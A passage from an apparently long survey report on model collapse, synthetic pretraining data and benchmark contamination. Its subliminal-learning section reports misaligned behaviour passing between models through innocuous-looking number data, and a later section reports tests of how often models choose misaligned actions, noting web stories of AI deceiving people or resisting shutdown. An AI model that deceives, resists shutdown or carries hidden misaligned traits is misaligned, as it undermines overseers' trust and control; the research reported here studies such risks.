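Accumulation did not preserve everything, either. In a parallel experiment with pictures of faces, models trained on accumulated data kept the main kinds of variation but seemed to stop generating glasses and accessories, though they could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph of someone wearing them. Their average error rose only slowly, so someone checking only that number could have missed the change.

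Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, repeated the comparison in the settings that Shumailov and colleagues had used. For the bell curve, they show that with $n$ new values per round, accumulation preserves an expected share of the variance equal to

$$\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})}{\pi/\sqrt{n}}$$

however many rounds follow. For 100 values per round this is 98 per cent, whereas replacement with maximum likelihood leaves 37 per cent after 100 rounds and eventually nothing. They also fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, on a set of roughly 12,500 instruction-following examples. It deteriorated under replacement and held steady under accumulation.

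Full accumulation requires each model to train on more data than the last, and a developer may not have the computing power. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested a compromise in which all the data remains available but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. Losses rose more than under full accumulation but usually levelled off, while under replacement they kept rising. The original data makes up a shrinking share of each sample. Once a developer has added nine batches of generated text, each as large as the original data, only a tenth of a random sample is original, unless the developer deliberately draws more of the original data.

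### How much human text is enough

In 2023, Alemohammad and colleagues asked whether a fixed stock of real data was enough to keep models from degrading. According to Gerstgrasser and colleagues, Alemohammad's team compared training on synthetic data alone, adding synthetic data to a fixed real dataset, and mixing in new real data every generation. They concluded that the fixed dataset only delayed the decline, and that models needed enough fresh real data in each generation to avoid it. In nearly all of their experiments, though, they drew synthetic data only from the latest model and discarded older synthetic data.

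The strictest answer comes from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, who argue that even 1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. They too study linear regression, but they give the synthetic data a persistent error, as if it came from a source with slightly wrong beliefs about how $y$ depends on the inputs. If $p$ is the synthetic share, $c^2$ the size of the disagreement between the synthetic source and the truth, and $n$ the number of observations, the test error is approximately

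$$E \approx \sigma^2\frac{d}{n} + p^2c^2$$

More data shrinks the first term towards zero but does not change the second. The error therefore levels off unless the synthetic share goes to zero. *Context Collapse* (2026), a survey, gives the critical share as 0.1 per cent, but in the theorem any fixed share above zero makes the error level off.

But the floor can be very low. If $\sigma^2$ and $c^2$ both equal one, a synthetic share of 1 per cent produces a floor of 0.0001, and the developer would need 10,000 observations per input variable before the floor mattered as much as ordinary noise. At a share of 10 per cent, the floor is 0.01 and matters as much as ordinary noise at only 100 observations per variable. The theorem establishes that some harm persists, and its size depends on how wrong the synthetic data is.

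This result also conflicts less with the $\pi^2/6$ bound than it appears to. Under accumulation, the regression error stays between 1 and 1.64 times its first value, however much synthetic data is added. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say this avoids collapse because the error is bounded, but it counts as collapse by the standard of Dohmatob and colleagues, who expect a larger dataset to produce a better model.

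Their results with real networks were more mixed. On images of handwritten digits, performance levelled off as predicted. They also trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on a mixture of simple stories and imitations written by an earlier GPT-2. The simple stories served as the real data, although a large model had written them too. Moderate amounts of imitation slowed improvement without stopping it, though the researchers expected it to stop eventually. Synthetic data often harmed larger models more than smaller ones, but the theory predicts that this pattern reverses once a model has more parameters than training examples.

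Whether synthetic data helps or hurts can also depend on how much human data a developer already has. Kazdan and colleagues found that a suitable amount of synthetic data reduced error when real data was scarce and increased it when real data was plentiful. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) reached a compatible conclusion in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*. Using a simple statistical model of language, they found that training on synthetic data alone always ends in collapse, while training on a mixture stays close to the original only if the developer limits the synthetic part.

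None of these results quite describes a developer who keeps crawling the web, receives new human and machine-written text together, and cannot tell them apart. Turgeman and Tirer analyse that case for the bell curve. Let $\alpha_t$ be the generated share of the batch that arrives in round $t$, $n_t$ the size of the batch, and $N_{t+1}$ the size of the whole pool afterwards. The model converges on the truth if and only if

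$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-\alpha_t)\frac{n_t}{N_{t+1}} = \infty$$

Each term is the share of the pool that consists of newly arrived human data. With batches of equal size, the fraction $n_t/N_{t+1}$ falls roughly as $1/t$, and the sum of $1/t$ is infinite, so any constant human share of each batch is enough, even 1 per cent. The share can even approach zero if it does so very slowly, as $1/\ln t$ does, but $1/\sqrt{t}$ falls too fast.

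Convergence can take impractically long, though. When less than half of each new batch is machine-written, the squared error in the mean falls in inverse proportion to the size of the pool, as it does with purely human data. Above one half, it falls more slowly. Halving the squared error requires a pool four times as large when 75 per cent of each batch is machine-written, 32 times as large at 90 per cent, and about $10^{15}$ times as large at 99 per cent. If no new human data arrives, the expected squared error never falls, but it never exceeds twice its initial value.

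A third or more of new English text is already machine-written, so the web may be close to the point where this theory predicts a slowdown. The exact threshold deserves little weight, though, because Turgeman and Tirer assume that all the generated data comes from the developer's current model, that the model has exactly the right form, and that it reproduces what it learned without bias. On the real web, many different models write the text, and people choose which outputs to publish. In Turgeman and Tirer's own test with an image generator, quality improved at first whenever the new data included some real images, but when the synthetic share was large, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory does not predict.

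Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, call for much more human data. They represent a model as a list of probabilities for $n$ possible outputs and look for a ratio of human to synthetic data that guarantees the model will stay near a stable point. Earlier work had found such a ratio using the straight-line distance between lists of probabilities, but that measure becomes uninformative when there are many possible outputs. Two models that each choose evenly among 5,000 outputs, with no output in common, are only 0.02 apart by this measure, so a guarantee that a model stays within 0.02 of its target would be nearly worthless. Marchi and colleagues instead use the Fisher–Rao distance, which for two such models is always at its maximum of $\pi/2$, however many outputs they choose among.

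The newer analysis's guarantee requires a ratio of human to synthetic items that grows very quickly with the number of outputs. For the error to shrink in proportion to $1/n$, the older analysis required about $n$ human items per synthetic item, while the newer one requires slightly more than $n^{2.5}$. Even for a model with two possible outputs, sampled at temperature 1, the newer condition requires more than eight human items per synthetic item.

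A developer who falls short of this ratio will not necessarily see collapse. Marchi and colleagues prove that enough human data guarantees stability, but not that less would fail. If the model samples at temperature 1 and learns its dataset perfectly, their equation reduces to a steady pull towards the human distribution, and any constant supply of human data is enough, much as Turgeman and Tirer found.

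When sampling is biased, it takes more human data to keep rare answers near their original frequency. Suppose that people give a rare answer 10 per cent of the time and a common one 90 per cent, and that the model samples at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities before rescaling them. The model would then give the rare answer only about 1 per cent of the time, and successive generations trained without human data would lose it. With equal amounts of human and synthetic data in each generation, the rare answer's share of the training data settles at about 5 per cent. With nine human items for each synthetic one, it settles at about 9 per cent. The rare answer survives in both cases, but no fixed ratio of human to synthetic data restores it to 10 per cent.

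The disagreement over quantities therefore stems mostly from different assumptions about the errors in synthetic data. Random errors partly cancel as data accumulates, so a small supply of human text can correct them. Errors that always skew in the same direction do not cancel, and human text can only dilute them. Language models make both kinds of error, but nobody has measured the proportions at the scale of a leading model.

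### Eight definitions of collapse

Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Three concern the model's error on real data, which must rise catastrophically, rise at all, or rise without limit, depending on the definition. Four concern the range of its output: variety shrinks to nothing, whole categories vanish or merge, rare cases disappear, or the model begins to produce things that never occurred in the original data. The remaining definition is that adding data improves the model less than it used to.

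Alemohammad and colleagues trained successive generations of an image generator on photographs of faces and a growing set of synthetic images. The generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked at the same graph and said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

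A single paper can also use more than one definition of collapse. Shumailov and colleagues define early collapse as the loss of rare cases and late collapse as convergence on something very different from the original. Yet their theorem about bell curves also shows that the expected distance from the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this happens because each model's mean drifts away from the true mean, not because variance is lost. In the 2023 version of the OPT-125m experiment, perplexity rose, fell back, and settled 12.5 to 50 per cent above its starting point. This result would not count as collapse under a definition that requires errors to grow without limit.

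Schaeffer and colleagues have a stake in this argument, since several of them also wrote the papers on accumulation. Still, their examples are sound, and other researchers have made the same complaint. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field still has no general definition of collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proposes another, based on what almost always happens in a single sequence of models rather than the average over many, because a developer can afford to train only one sequence. This definition also covers the corrected bell curve, whose average variance stays constant while nearly every individual run collapses.

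How urgent the problem looks depends on the definition of collapse. In the simple model that learns by counting, the number of generations before only one item remains is proportional to the size of the dataset multiplied by the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of its variety. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that with a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. Rare items can disappear much sooner, since one that appears once in the dataset has a 37 per cent chance of vanishing in the first round. The researchers expect models to avoid catastrophic failure but to lose some rare material, and they consider it unclear how much or how fast.

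People who write in less common languages, or whose experiences seldom appear online, could lose the most. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that models may collapse earlier and more severely for low-resource languages. Counting broad categories may not reveal such losses. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026), Zhang, Du and Luhan trained image generators on pictures of clothing. Each round used some real pictures and some altered copies of the previous model's output. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 per cent of their original share. A language could likewise keep its share of a model's output while the prose drifted away from how its speakers write.

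### What the theory implies for keeping old text

Keeping the original data helps in nearly all of these models, regardless of how collapse is defined. It limits the error in regression and preserves the variance of a bell curve, and it prevented serious decline in the language-model experiments. Researchers disagree about how much human text a developer needs alongside the originals, with answers ranging from any constant share to many times the amount of synthetic text. Developers can decide whether to keep old data without settling that dispute, because storing text costs very little compared with training a model and nobody can reconstruct a lost original from a model's output.

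According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), recovery is nearly impossible once a model has collapsed. This is true of a sequence of models that is no longer trained on the original data, but a developer who still has that data can discard the damaged models and train a new one.

Labels that identify human text become more valuable as the share of machine-written text grows. Turgeman and Tirer calculate that when 90 to 95 per cent of new data is generated and the pool holds a million samples, identifying the human samples would multiply the number of independent human samples the data is worth by about a thousand. When less than half is generated, the benefit stays modest however large the pool. Dohmatob and colleagues tested a method that repeatedly mixes labelled human data with synthetic data of improving quality. It restored normal learning but did consistently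 worse than training on the human data alone. They too recommend preserving and labelling real data. A store of old text with reliable dates would supply such labels with little effort, at least for the period it covers.

An old corpus is not enough on its own, however. In the bell-curve theory, a fixed stock of original data keeps the error from growing much, but only new human data reduces it. These models also assume a fixed truth, although language and events change.

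Schaeffer and colleagues mention setting real data aside as a possible safeguard, but say no extra work is needed because the leading AI companies have already collected it. That addresses the concern about those companies' own models, but it doesn't help developers who start later. The recursive experiments also assume that developers use the previous model's output unfiltered, whereas a company that produces synthetic data on purpose can check it and discard most of it.

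## What deliberate use of synthetic data shows

Developers have trained models on very large amounts of synthetic text for years, and the models have kept improving. This is the best evidence that training data need not be free of machine-written text. According to the *Synthetic Data Playbook* from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, NVIDIA used language models to rephrase around 2 trillion tokens of web text for its Nemotron-CC dataset. That is about eight times the size of the Harvard books collection. The Chinese company Z.ai generated 500 billion tokens of worked reasoning for its GLM-4.5 models. After pretraining its SmolLM3 model, Hugging Face trained it further, almost entirely on the output of other companies' models.

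### How developers make it

The most common method is rephrasing. A developer has a model rewrite web pages, for example in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers, and trains on the result. The facts come mostly from the page's human author and the wording from the model. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Recycling the Web*, used a more elaborate version called REWIRE. They started with web pages that had passed simple rules on length and repetition. They asked Llama 3.3 70B, a large Meta model, to work out each page's purpose, reason about how to achieve it, and write a better page. A classifier scored the rewritten pages, and the researchers kept the top 10 per cent. About 82 per cent of this text came from pages that a strict quality filter would have discarded.

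Textbook-style generation uses much less of the original text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) sampled keywords from Common Crawl and had a seven-billion-parameter model write textbook chapters on them, often with exercises. People supplied only the topics, and the rest came from what the model had learned in training. SynthLLM, the system described in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025), falls somewhere between the two methods. It extracts concepts from many web documents and recombines them into new mathematical material.

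In a third method, the developer generates many candidates and discards those that fail a check. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's software for building pipelines that do this. To produce examples of database queries, for instance, a pipeline can choose a database layout, write a request a user might make, generate a query that answers it, test whether the query is valid, and have another model score it against a list of criteria. People still choose the layouts and criteria, and often supply documents for the model to start from.

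All three methods also depend on human text indirectly, because the generator was trained on it. Meta pretrained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens of publicly available data, about 200 times the 72 billion tokens of web text in the smallest REWIRE experiment.

### What controlled studies found

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models of 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, and measured each model's loss on unseen human text. With large amounts of training data, a mixture of one third rephrased pages and two thirds ordinary web text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Rephrased pages on their own were no faster than web text, and textbooks on their own were notably worse. A mixture with one third textbooks did better than pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds remained worse. In a finer search,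 the best share of rephrased text was around 30 per cent.

They also fitted a formula that predicts the loss $L$ from the number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$:

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

The last term, $E$, is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The theorem of Dohmatob and colleagues suggests that synthetic data should raise this floor, but Kang and colleagues estimated a lower floor for every mixture than for web text alone. These results may conflict less than they seem to, because the theorem assumes that the real data matches the test data, whereas Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web pages as their real data and tested on a selection that includes books and encyclopedia articles. Tidy rephrasings may be closer to that test data than raw web pages are. The estimates of $E$ also extrapolate far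 beyond the models they trained.

Nguyen and colleagues compared synthetic text with filtered web text, a stronger baseline than unfiltered text. They assumed that good web text is scarce, so they trained the baseline model only on the top tenth of the web pages, repeated four times. Adding an equal amount of rewritten text improved the average score on 22 tasks, and the gain grew with model size. At 1 and 7 billion parameters, adding rewritten text helped more than doubling the supply of filtered web pages. At 3 billion, doubling the supply helped slightly more, unless the researchers tuned the mixture to 40 per cent rewritten text. This comparison slightly favours rewriting, because the much larger Llama model that rewrote the text could add knowledge from text outside the pool.

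The third study, *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, is a companion to Hugging Face's playbook. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) rewrote web pages as mathematical word problems, tables with a question, FAQs, and tutorials. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half of them synthetic, and averaged the scores on 12 benchmarks. All four formats beat DCLM, the best web dataset they tested, but most older styles of rephrasing, including Wikipedia style, did not.

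| Experiment | Web text only | Synthetic only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, 1 billion parameters | 28.9 | 27.0 | 29.9 |
| The same, 3 billion | 36.2 | 31.7 | 37.5 |
| The same, 7 billion | 42.0 | – | 44.5 |
| Niklaus and colleagues, word problems | 13.8 | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| The same, tutorials | 13.8 | 12.3 | 14.3 |

The two groups used different benchmarks, so scores are not comparable across groups. The mixture did best in every row, though word problems alone came very close.

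The studies disagree about the best mixture. Niklaus and colleagues found gains at every synthetic share from 10 to 90 per cent, with a peak between 60 and 80, well above the 30 per cent that Kang and colleagues recommend. The most likely reason is that Kang's team measured how well a model predicts human prose, while Niklaus's team measured how well it answers benchmark questions. Rewriting a page as a table with a question gives the model practice at something close to those benchmark questions. With the best generator, the table format raised the score on SQuAD, a reading test built from Wikipedia, by 18.7 points. That gain alone adds about 1.6 points to the average score across the 12 tests, which rose by a mean of 2.8 points across the four formats. Scores on two tests of everyday common sense were lower than with web text.

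In both studies, a bigger generator was not necessarily better. Kang and colleagues got better text from a model with 8 billion parameters than from one with 3 billion, but no further gain from one with 70 billion. Niklaus and colleagues found little benefit beyond 1 billion. Rephrasing seems to require competent editing more than broad knowledge, which fits the idea that much of the value comes from the original page.

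These results are strong evidence against the claim that any synthetic text spoils a model. They are weaker evidence that developers can do without old human text, because much of the human text in the mixtures was old. Nguyen and colleagues drew on DCLM's pool of web pages, which *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) describes as pre-2023 and likely to contain only a small amount of AI-generated text. Kang and colleagues used crawls that end in the spring of 2023, and tested their models on text from the Pile, published in 2020, and Wikipedia articles collected in 2016. Both teams therefore added synthetic text to a nearly uncontaminated corpus, and Kang's team also tested its models on uncontaminated text. Niklaus and colleagues used FineWeb, which includes later crawls, but did not compare its older pages with its newer ones.

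### When a check can replace an author

In mathematics and code, a good check makes it largely irrelevant who wrote an answer. Suppose that a model gives a correct answer with probability $p$, and that a checker accepts a share $s$ of the correct answers and $f$ of the wrong ones. The correct share of the accepted answers is then

$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}$$

If a model is right 30 per cent of the time, and a checker accepts 95 per cent of its correct answers and 2 per cent of its wrong ones, about 95 per cent of the answers it accepts are correct. A checker this good can be quite simple. It may run a program on inputs with known outputs, or substitute a solution back into an equation.

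The developer may have only another model to check answers to history questions. If that model makes the same errors as the generator and accepts 60 per cent of its wrong answers, only about 40 per cent of the surviving answers are correct. The developer could instead check dates and names against reliable documents, but only if someone has kept them. Even accurate documents would not settle why a government fell, because historians who agree on the facts still disagree about causes.

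Style and opinion are harder still to check. A model can write a convincing letter to a newspaper from a retired miner, but no program can establish whether retired miners write like that. The only way to find out is to compare it with letters that miners wrote. Likewise, ten thousand generated opinions on a new tax may all be coherent without showing how many people hold them. For style and opinion, a text is informative partly because a person wrote it.

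Checks have limits in mathematics and code too. A program can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests don't cover. Checking also favours easy problems. If a model solves one problem in 90 per cent of its attempts and another in 1 per cent, equal numbers of attempts yield 90 times as many correct solutions to the first. More synthetic data also brings diminishing returns. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* reports that improvements in the SynthLLM experiments on mathematics tailed off near 300 billion tokens, and that a model with 8 billion parameters peaked at about 1 trillion.

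Developers' filters for web pages mostly test the form of the text, so they can't replace these checks. Zhang and colleagues found a Nepenthes page in FineWeb that consisted of randomly chained phrases, yet FineWeb's language filter had classified it as English with a confidence of 0.985. A fluent page with a false date would pass just as easily.

### Tests on ordinary web crawls

Developers who rephrase pages know which text is synthetic, choose the generator and can discard bad output. They can't do any of this with the machine-written pages in a new crawl. The obvious way to measure the effect of those pages is to compare the same model trained on crawls from before and after 2022, but very few researchers have published such a comparison.

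Hugging Face's *FineWeb* (2024) compared Common Crawl snapshots by training two 1.8-billion-parameter models on each, 192 in total, with 27 billion tokens per model. Every snapshot received the same basic filtering and removal of duplicates. Some snapshots produced much better benchmark scores than others, and the last few did well. To see whether synthetic text might be involved, the researchers counted words and phrases that ChatGPT favours. Their frequency was roughly flat until early 2023 and then rose steeply. The researchers concluded that synthetic text did not seem to do drastic harm and might even have helped, but that this might not hold for much larger training runs.

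This result is reassuring about the web of early 2024, but machine-written text has since become more common. The growth rates that Visokay and colleagues estimated imply that about 7 per cent of pages contained such text then, compared with 24 per cent by August 2026. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of machine-written text, because crawls differ in the sites they cover and in how recent their facts are. Hugging Face looked for explanations in the most common sites and in leaked test questions, but found nothing conclusive. The benchmarks also consisted of questions with set answers, so a model could do well on them even as its prose became more uniform.

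Nobody seems to have published the more direct experiment of training models on human-written web pages mixed with measured amounts of machine-written ones. Kang and colleagues ran a similar grid search with ten synthetic shares from zero to 100 per cent, but they generated the synthetic text themselves. Many generated web articles start from a short request, so they are more like the team's synthetic textbooks than its rephrased pages. The best share of textbook text was often under 5 per cent in small training runs and rose in larger ones.

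There is some theoretical hope for developers who can't separate human text from synthetic text. In *Learning from Synthetic Data*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) prove that repeatedly choosing the model that best fits all the data can stall when more than half of each new batch carries labels from earlier models. They also show that other learning algorithms still reach the right answer, whatever that share is, but their proof doesn't account for how much computation those algorithms would need.

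### Sameness and copied errors

A model can score well on benchmarks after training on text that is less varied than human writing. Niklaus and colleagues noticed this when they compared word problems from two models. Qwen 3 followed instructions perfectly, and all 1,000 of its sampled outputs had a distinct problem and solution. SmolLM2 gave a complete solution in only 68 per cent of cases, yet the models trained on its text did better than those trained on Qwen 3's.

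The researchers attribute this to "template collapse", in which a generator keeps repeating the same pattern. In a larger sample of 10,000 outputs, 7,619 of Qwen 3's began with the word "Problem", while SmolLM2 produced 1,897 different openings. Variety is probably not the entire explanation, because SmolLM2's training had included rewriting exercises, which may also have helped. Mixing in ordinary web text restored much of the common-sense performance that purely synthetic training had lost.

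Synthetic text can also pass on mistakes. People who misremember a date tend to get it wrong in different ways, and other pages correct them, but a single model that writes a million textbook chapters may repeat the same mistake wherever the subject comes up. Kang and colleagues note that the Microsoft developers of Phi-4, which relies heavily on textbook-style data, acknowledged limited factual grounding and a greater risk of invented facts. Rephrasing carries less of this risk when the model keeps to its source. REWIRE loses some of that protection because it is designed to let the generator add to the page.

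### Traits that pass through numbers

A model can pass some of its traits to another model through text that seems unrelated to them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, call this subliminal learning. In their main experiments, they gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it produce sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on these numbers came to favour owls too. Broad misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that conflicts with what developers intend, passed to the student in the same way.

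Reading the data would not have revealed the problem, since it contained only numbers. *Subliminal Learning*, an earlier account of the work by Cloud and colleagues, states that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share the same base model. This makes subliminal learning much less of a worry for web crawls, because the web contains text from many models and developers usually pretrain new models from fresh random weights. The risk is greater when a company fine-tunes one copy of a model on text from another copy. Recording which model wrote each synthetic document would help in that case, since the label "machine-written" would not show whether the two models share a base model.

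The condition may not be absolute. DAIR.AI's summary, *Subliminal Learning*, reports that the 2026 version adds an experiment in which a trait passed between handwritten-digit recognition networks with different starting weights. A Nature Asia press release says that the mechanism remains unclear and that the traits were simple.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect to be fragile in language models. LoRA is a cheap way to fine-tune a model. It leaves the original table of weights $W_0$ alone and learns a small correction to it:

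$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are two narrow tables, $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and the rank $r$ limits how complex the correction can be. The researchers had a Qwen model that "loved" wolves generate numbers, then fine-tuned another copy on them. The second model named wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before this training. Afterwards, the figure was 1 per cent at rank 2, 50 per cent at rank 32 and 10 per cent at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA.

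It also depended on the instructions at the start of each conversation. The 50 per cent figure came from tests with the same opening instructions as in training, which told the model that it was Qwen. With no opening instructions, the figure was 13 per cent.

Pretraining changes all of a model's weights, so these results give little reason to expect web text to pass on traits in this way. The word "artifact" in the title is a bit strong, though, because developers often use LoRA, and Nief and colleagues found the effect for more animals than the original study did. Cloud's team also saw it reliably in OpenAI's models, through a fine-tuning service whose method OpenAI has not disclosed. A filter aimed at one trait may not be enough, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that related traits tend to pass to the student together.

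### What models learn from text about AI

A text can also influence a model through its plain meaning. The web contains many novels, news articles and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. A model that learns from them how an "AI assistant" behaves might behave the same way.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. One model received the ordinary mixture of web text. For another, they removed documents that mentioned AI or hostile non-human minds, about 9 per cent of the pretraining data. Two more received the ordinary mixture plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, which showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other. They then gave each model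 thousands of scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the misaligned one.

| Training text | Scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, even on scenarios the synthetic documents did not cover, while the bad examples had a small effect that did not carry over to those scenarios. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so 45 and 51 per cent are both close to guessing. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that text can teach a model to choose the aligned action than that stories about dangerous AI make it choose the misaligned one. Choosing between two written options is also a limited test of how a model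 would act on real tasks.

Some of the benefit survived later training. After identical fine-tuning, and when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had seen good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the good examples only in the last tenth of base training achieved most of the effect. Average performance on seven tests of general ability fell by at most four percentage points. The model that had seen bad examples also chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that bad examples simply do lasting damage.

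A cutoff date would do little to remove this influence. Tice and colleagues took their pretraining text from DCLM, so nearly all of it predated ChatGPT, yet removing the text about AI changed their results. Their blocklist included HAL 9000, the murderous computer in a 1968 film. The most effective remedy they found was adding more machine-written text.

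## How test questions leak into training data

Developers search their training data for benchmark questions mostly by looking for exact matches, but many leaked questions no longer match the original word for word.

### How the questions get in

Benchmark developers usually publish their questions so that others can use them, and websites copy the questions. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of open French-English models, describes an educational website that posted much of the electrical engineering part of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, with answers and explanations. The site was in the DCLM web dataset and so reached the training data of the open model OLMo 2. About 24 per cent of MMLU questions appear word for word in OLMo 2's data, compared with 1 per cent for the first OLMo. These figures are rough, because the search missed copies with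 different formatting and counted stock phrases such as "Which of the following statements is true?" as matches.

A test and a training corpus can also share a source. In HellaSwag, a model must choose the best continuation of a passage, and many of the passages come from the how-to site WikiHow. A crawler that downloads WikiHow collects the correct endings even if it never visits a page about HellaSwag. Godey and colleagues found that OLMo 2's training data contained the end of the prompt followed by the correct continuation for 19 per cent of the WikiHow questions.

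Answers can also leak, sometimes without the questions. SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, consists of old bug reports from public software projects, and the projects' code includes the programmers' fixes. A maths problem may be secret even though an obscure paper that solves most of it has been online for years.

People also reword questions for homework sheets and translate them into other languages. A French version of an English question can share hardly any words with the original and still teach a model the same solution. Synthetic data adds more variants. A developer who has a model rewrite web pages as questions and answers may turn one leaked question into twenty reworded ones. A model asked to invent exercises may also reproduce some that it saw in training.

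### Why exact matching misses most copies

Developers usually decontaminate training data by removing any document that shares a run of, say, 13 consecutive words with a test question. Changing every thirteenth word defeats this, so five substitutions can hide a 65-word question. Matching shorter runs would catch more copies, but would also remove unrelated pages that contain common phrases.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much this method misses. They looked for "semantic duplicates", training examples that would teach a model to solve a test question even though the wording differs. They searched about 260 gigabytes of text used to train Olmo 3, a later model in the OLMo series. The text, which Olmo 3's developers had already decontaminated, included all of the post-training data and 1 per cent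 of the pretraining data.

The researchers converted the texts into embeddings and selected those closest to each test question. A Gemini model judged whether each pair was a duplicate, and a stronger one rechecked the pairs the first had accepted. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76 per cent of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. They then ran standard decontamination methods on the confirmed duplicates to measure what share of them each method would remove.

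| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of 13 words, as for GPT-3 | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Runs of 50 characters, as for GPT-4 | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Olmo 3's method | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's method | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods together | 10.9% | 0.6% |

The 76 per cent figure may be too high. The judge examined up to 100 candidates per problem in each dataset, and with 100 candidates even a 1 per cent false-positive rate would give 63 per cent of problems at least one false duplicate. In a hand-checked sample, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5 per cent of non-duplicates, though the recheck presumably removed many of those. Spiesberger and colleagues, however, consider their figures lower bounds, because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some real duplicates. A more conservative estimate is 28 per cent, the share of CodeForces problems whose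 single closest match was a duplicate.

The MBPP result is more reliable, since about 40 per cent of the closest texts were duplicates, but it less clearly shows a fault in the training data. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Many programmers have published such functions without knowing of the benchmark. A model that learned from them has learned some programming, but its score doesn't show whether it could solve a less familiar problem.

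The same search also turned up word-for-word copies of at least 49.5 per cent of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in one of Olmo 3's post-training datasets. Olmo's developers had reported scores on that benchmark and have since fixed the error.

### How much leakage raises scores

Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half to measure the effect on scores. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or variants of one half, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. One of the three, MuSR, consists of questions about long stories such as murder mysteries.

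| Fine-tuning data | Score before | Copied half, after | Other half, after | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
| MuSR, variants | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3 → 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
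| MBPP, variants | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

On MuSR, the model improved just as much on the questions it had not seen, so deleting the leaked questions from the test would not have removed the inflation. The researchers call this "shallow generalization" because the model improved on the benchmark but not on a related one. That comparison is weak because the benchmark related to MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored close to guessing on it, and the one paired with the logic puzzles consists of science questions. For MBPP, where the related benchmark is another programming test, training on variants raised the related score by 12 points, which looks more like ordinary learning.

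The researchers then tried what they considered a realistic dose. About 40 per cent of the closest 0.1 per cent of training texts were duplicates of a given MBPP problem, which works out at 4 in every 10,000 examples. They gave 125 MuSR questions four variants each and put these 500 variants into a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples. Three models then scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than the same models fine-tuned on clean data. (For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean version got worse during training.)

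The dose is realistic for elementary Python exercises, such as flattening a list, but the search found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. The experiment shows what would happen if a harder benchmark leaked as thoroughly as those exercises, and most harder benchmarks probably don't.
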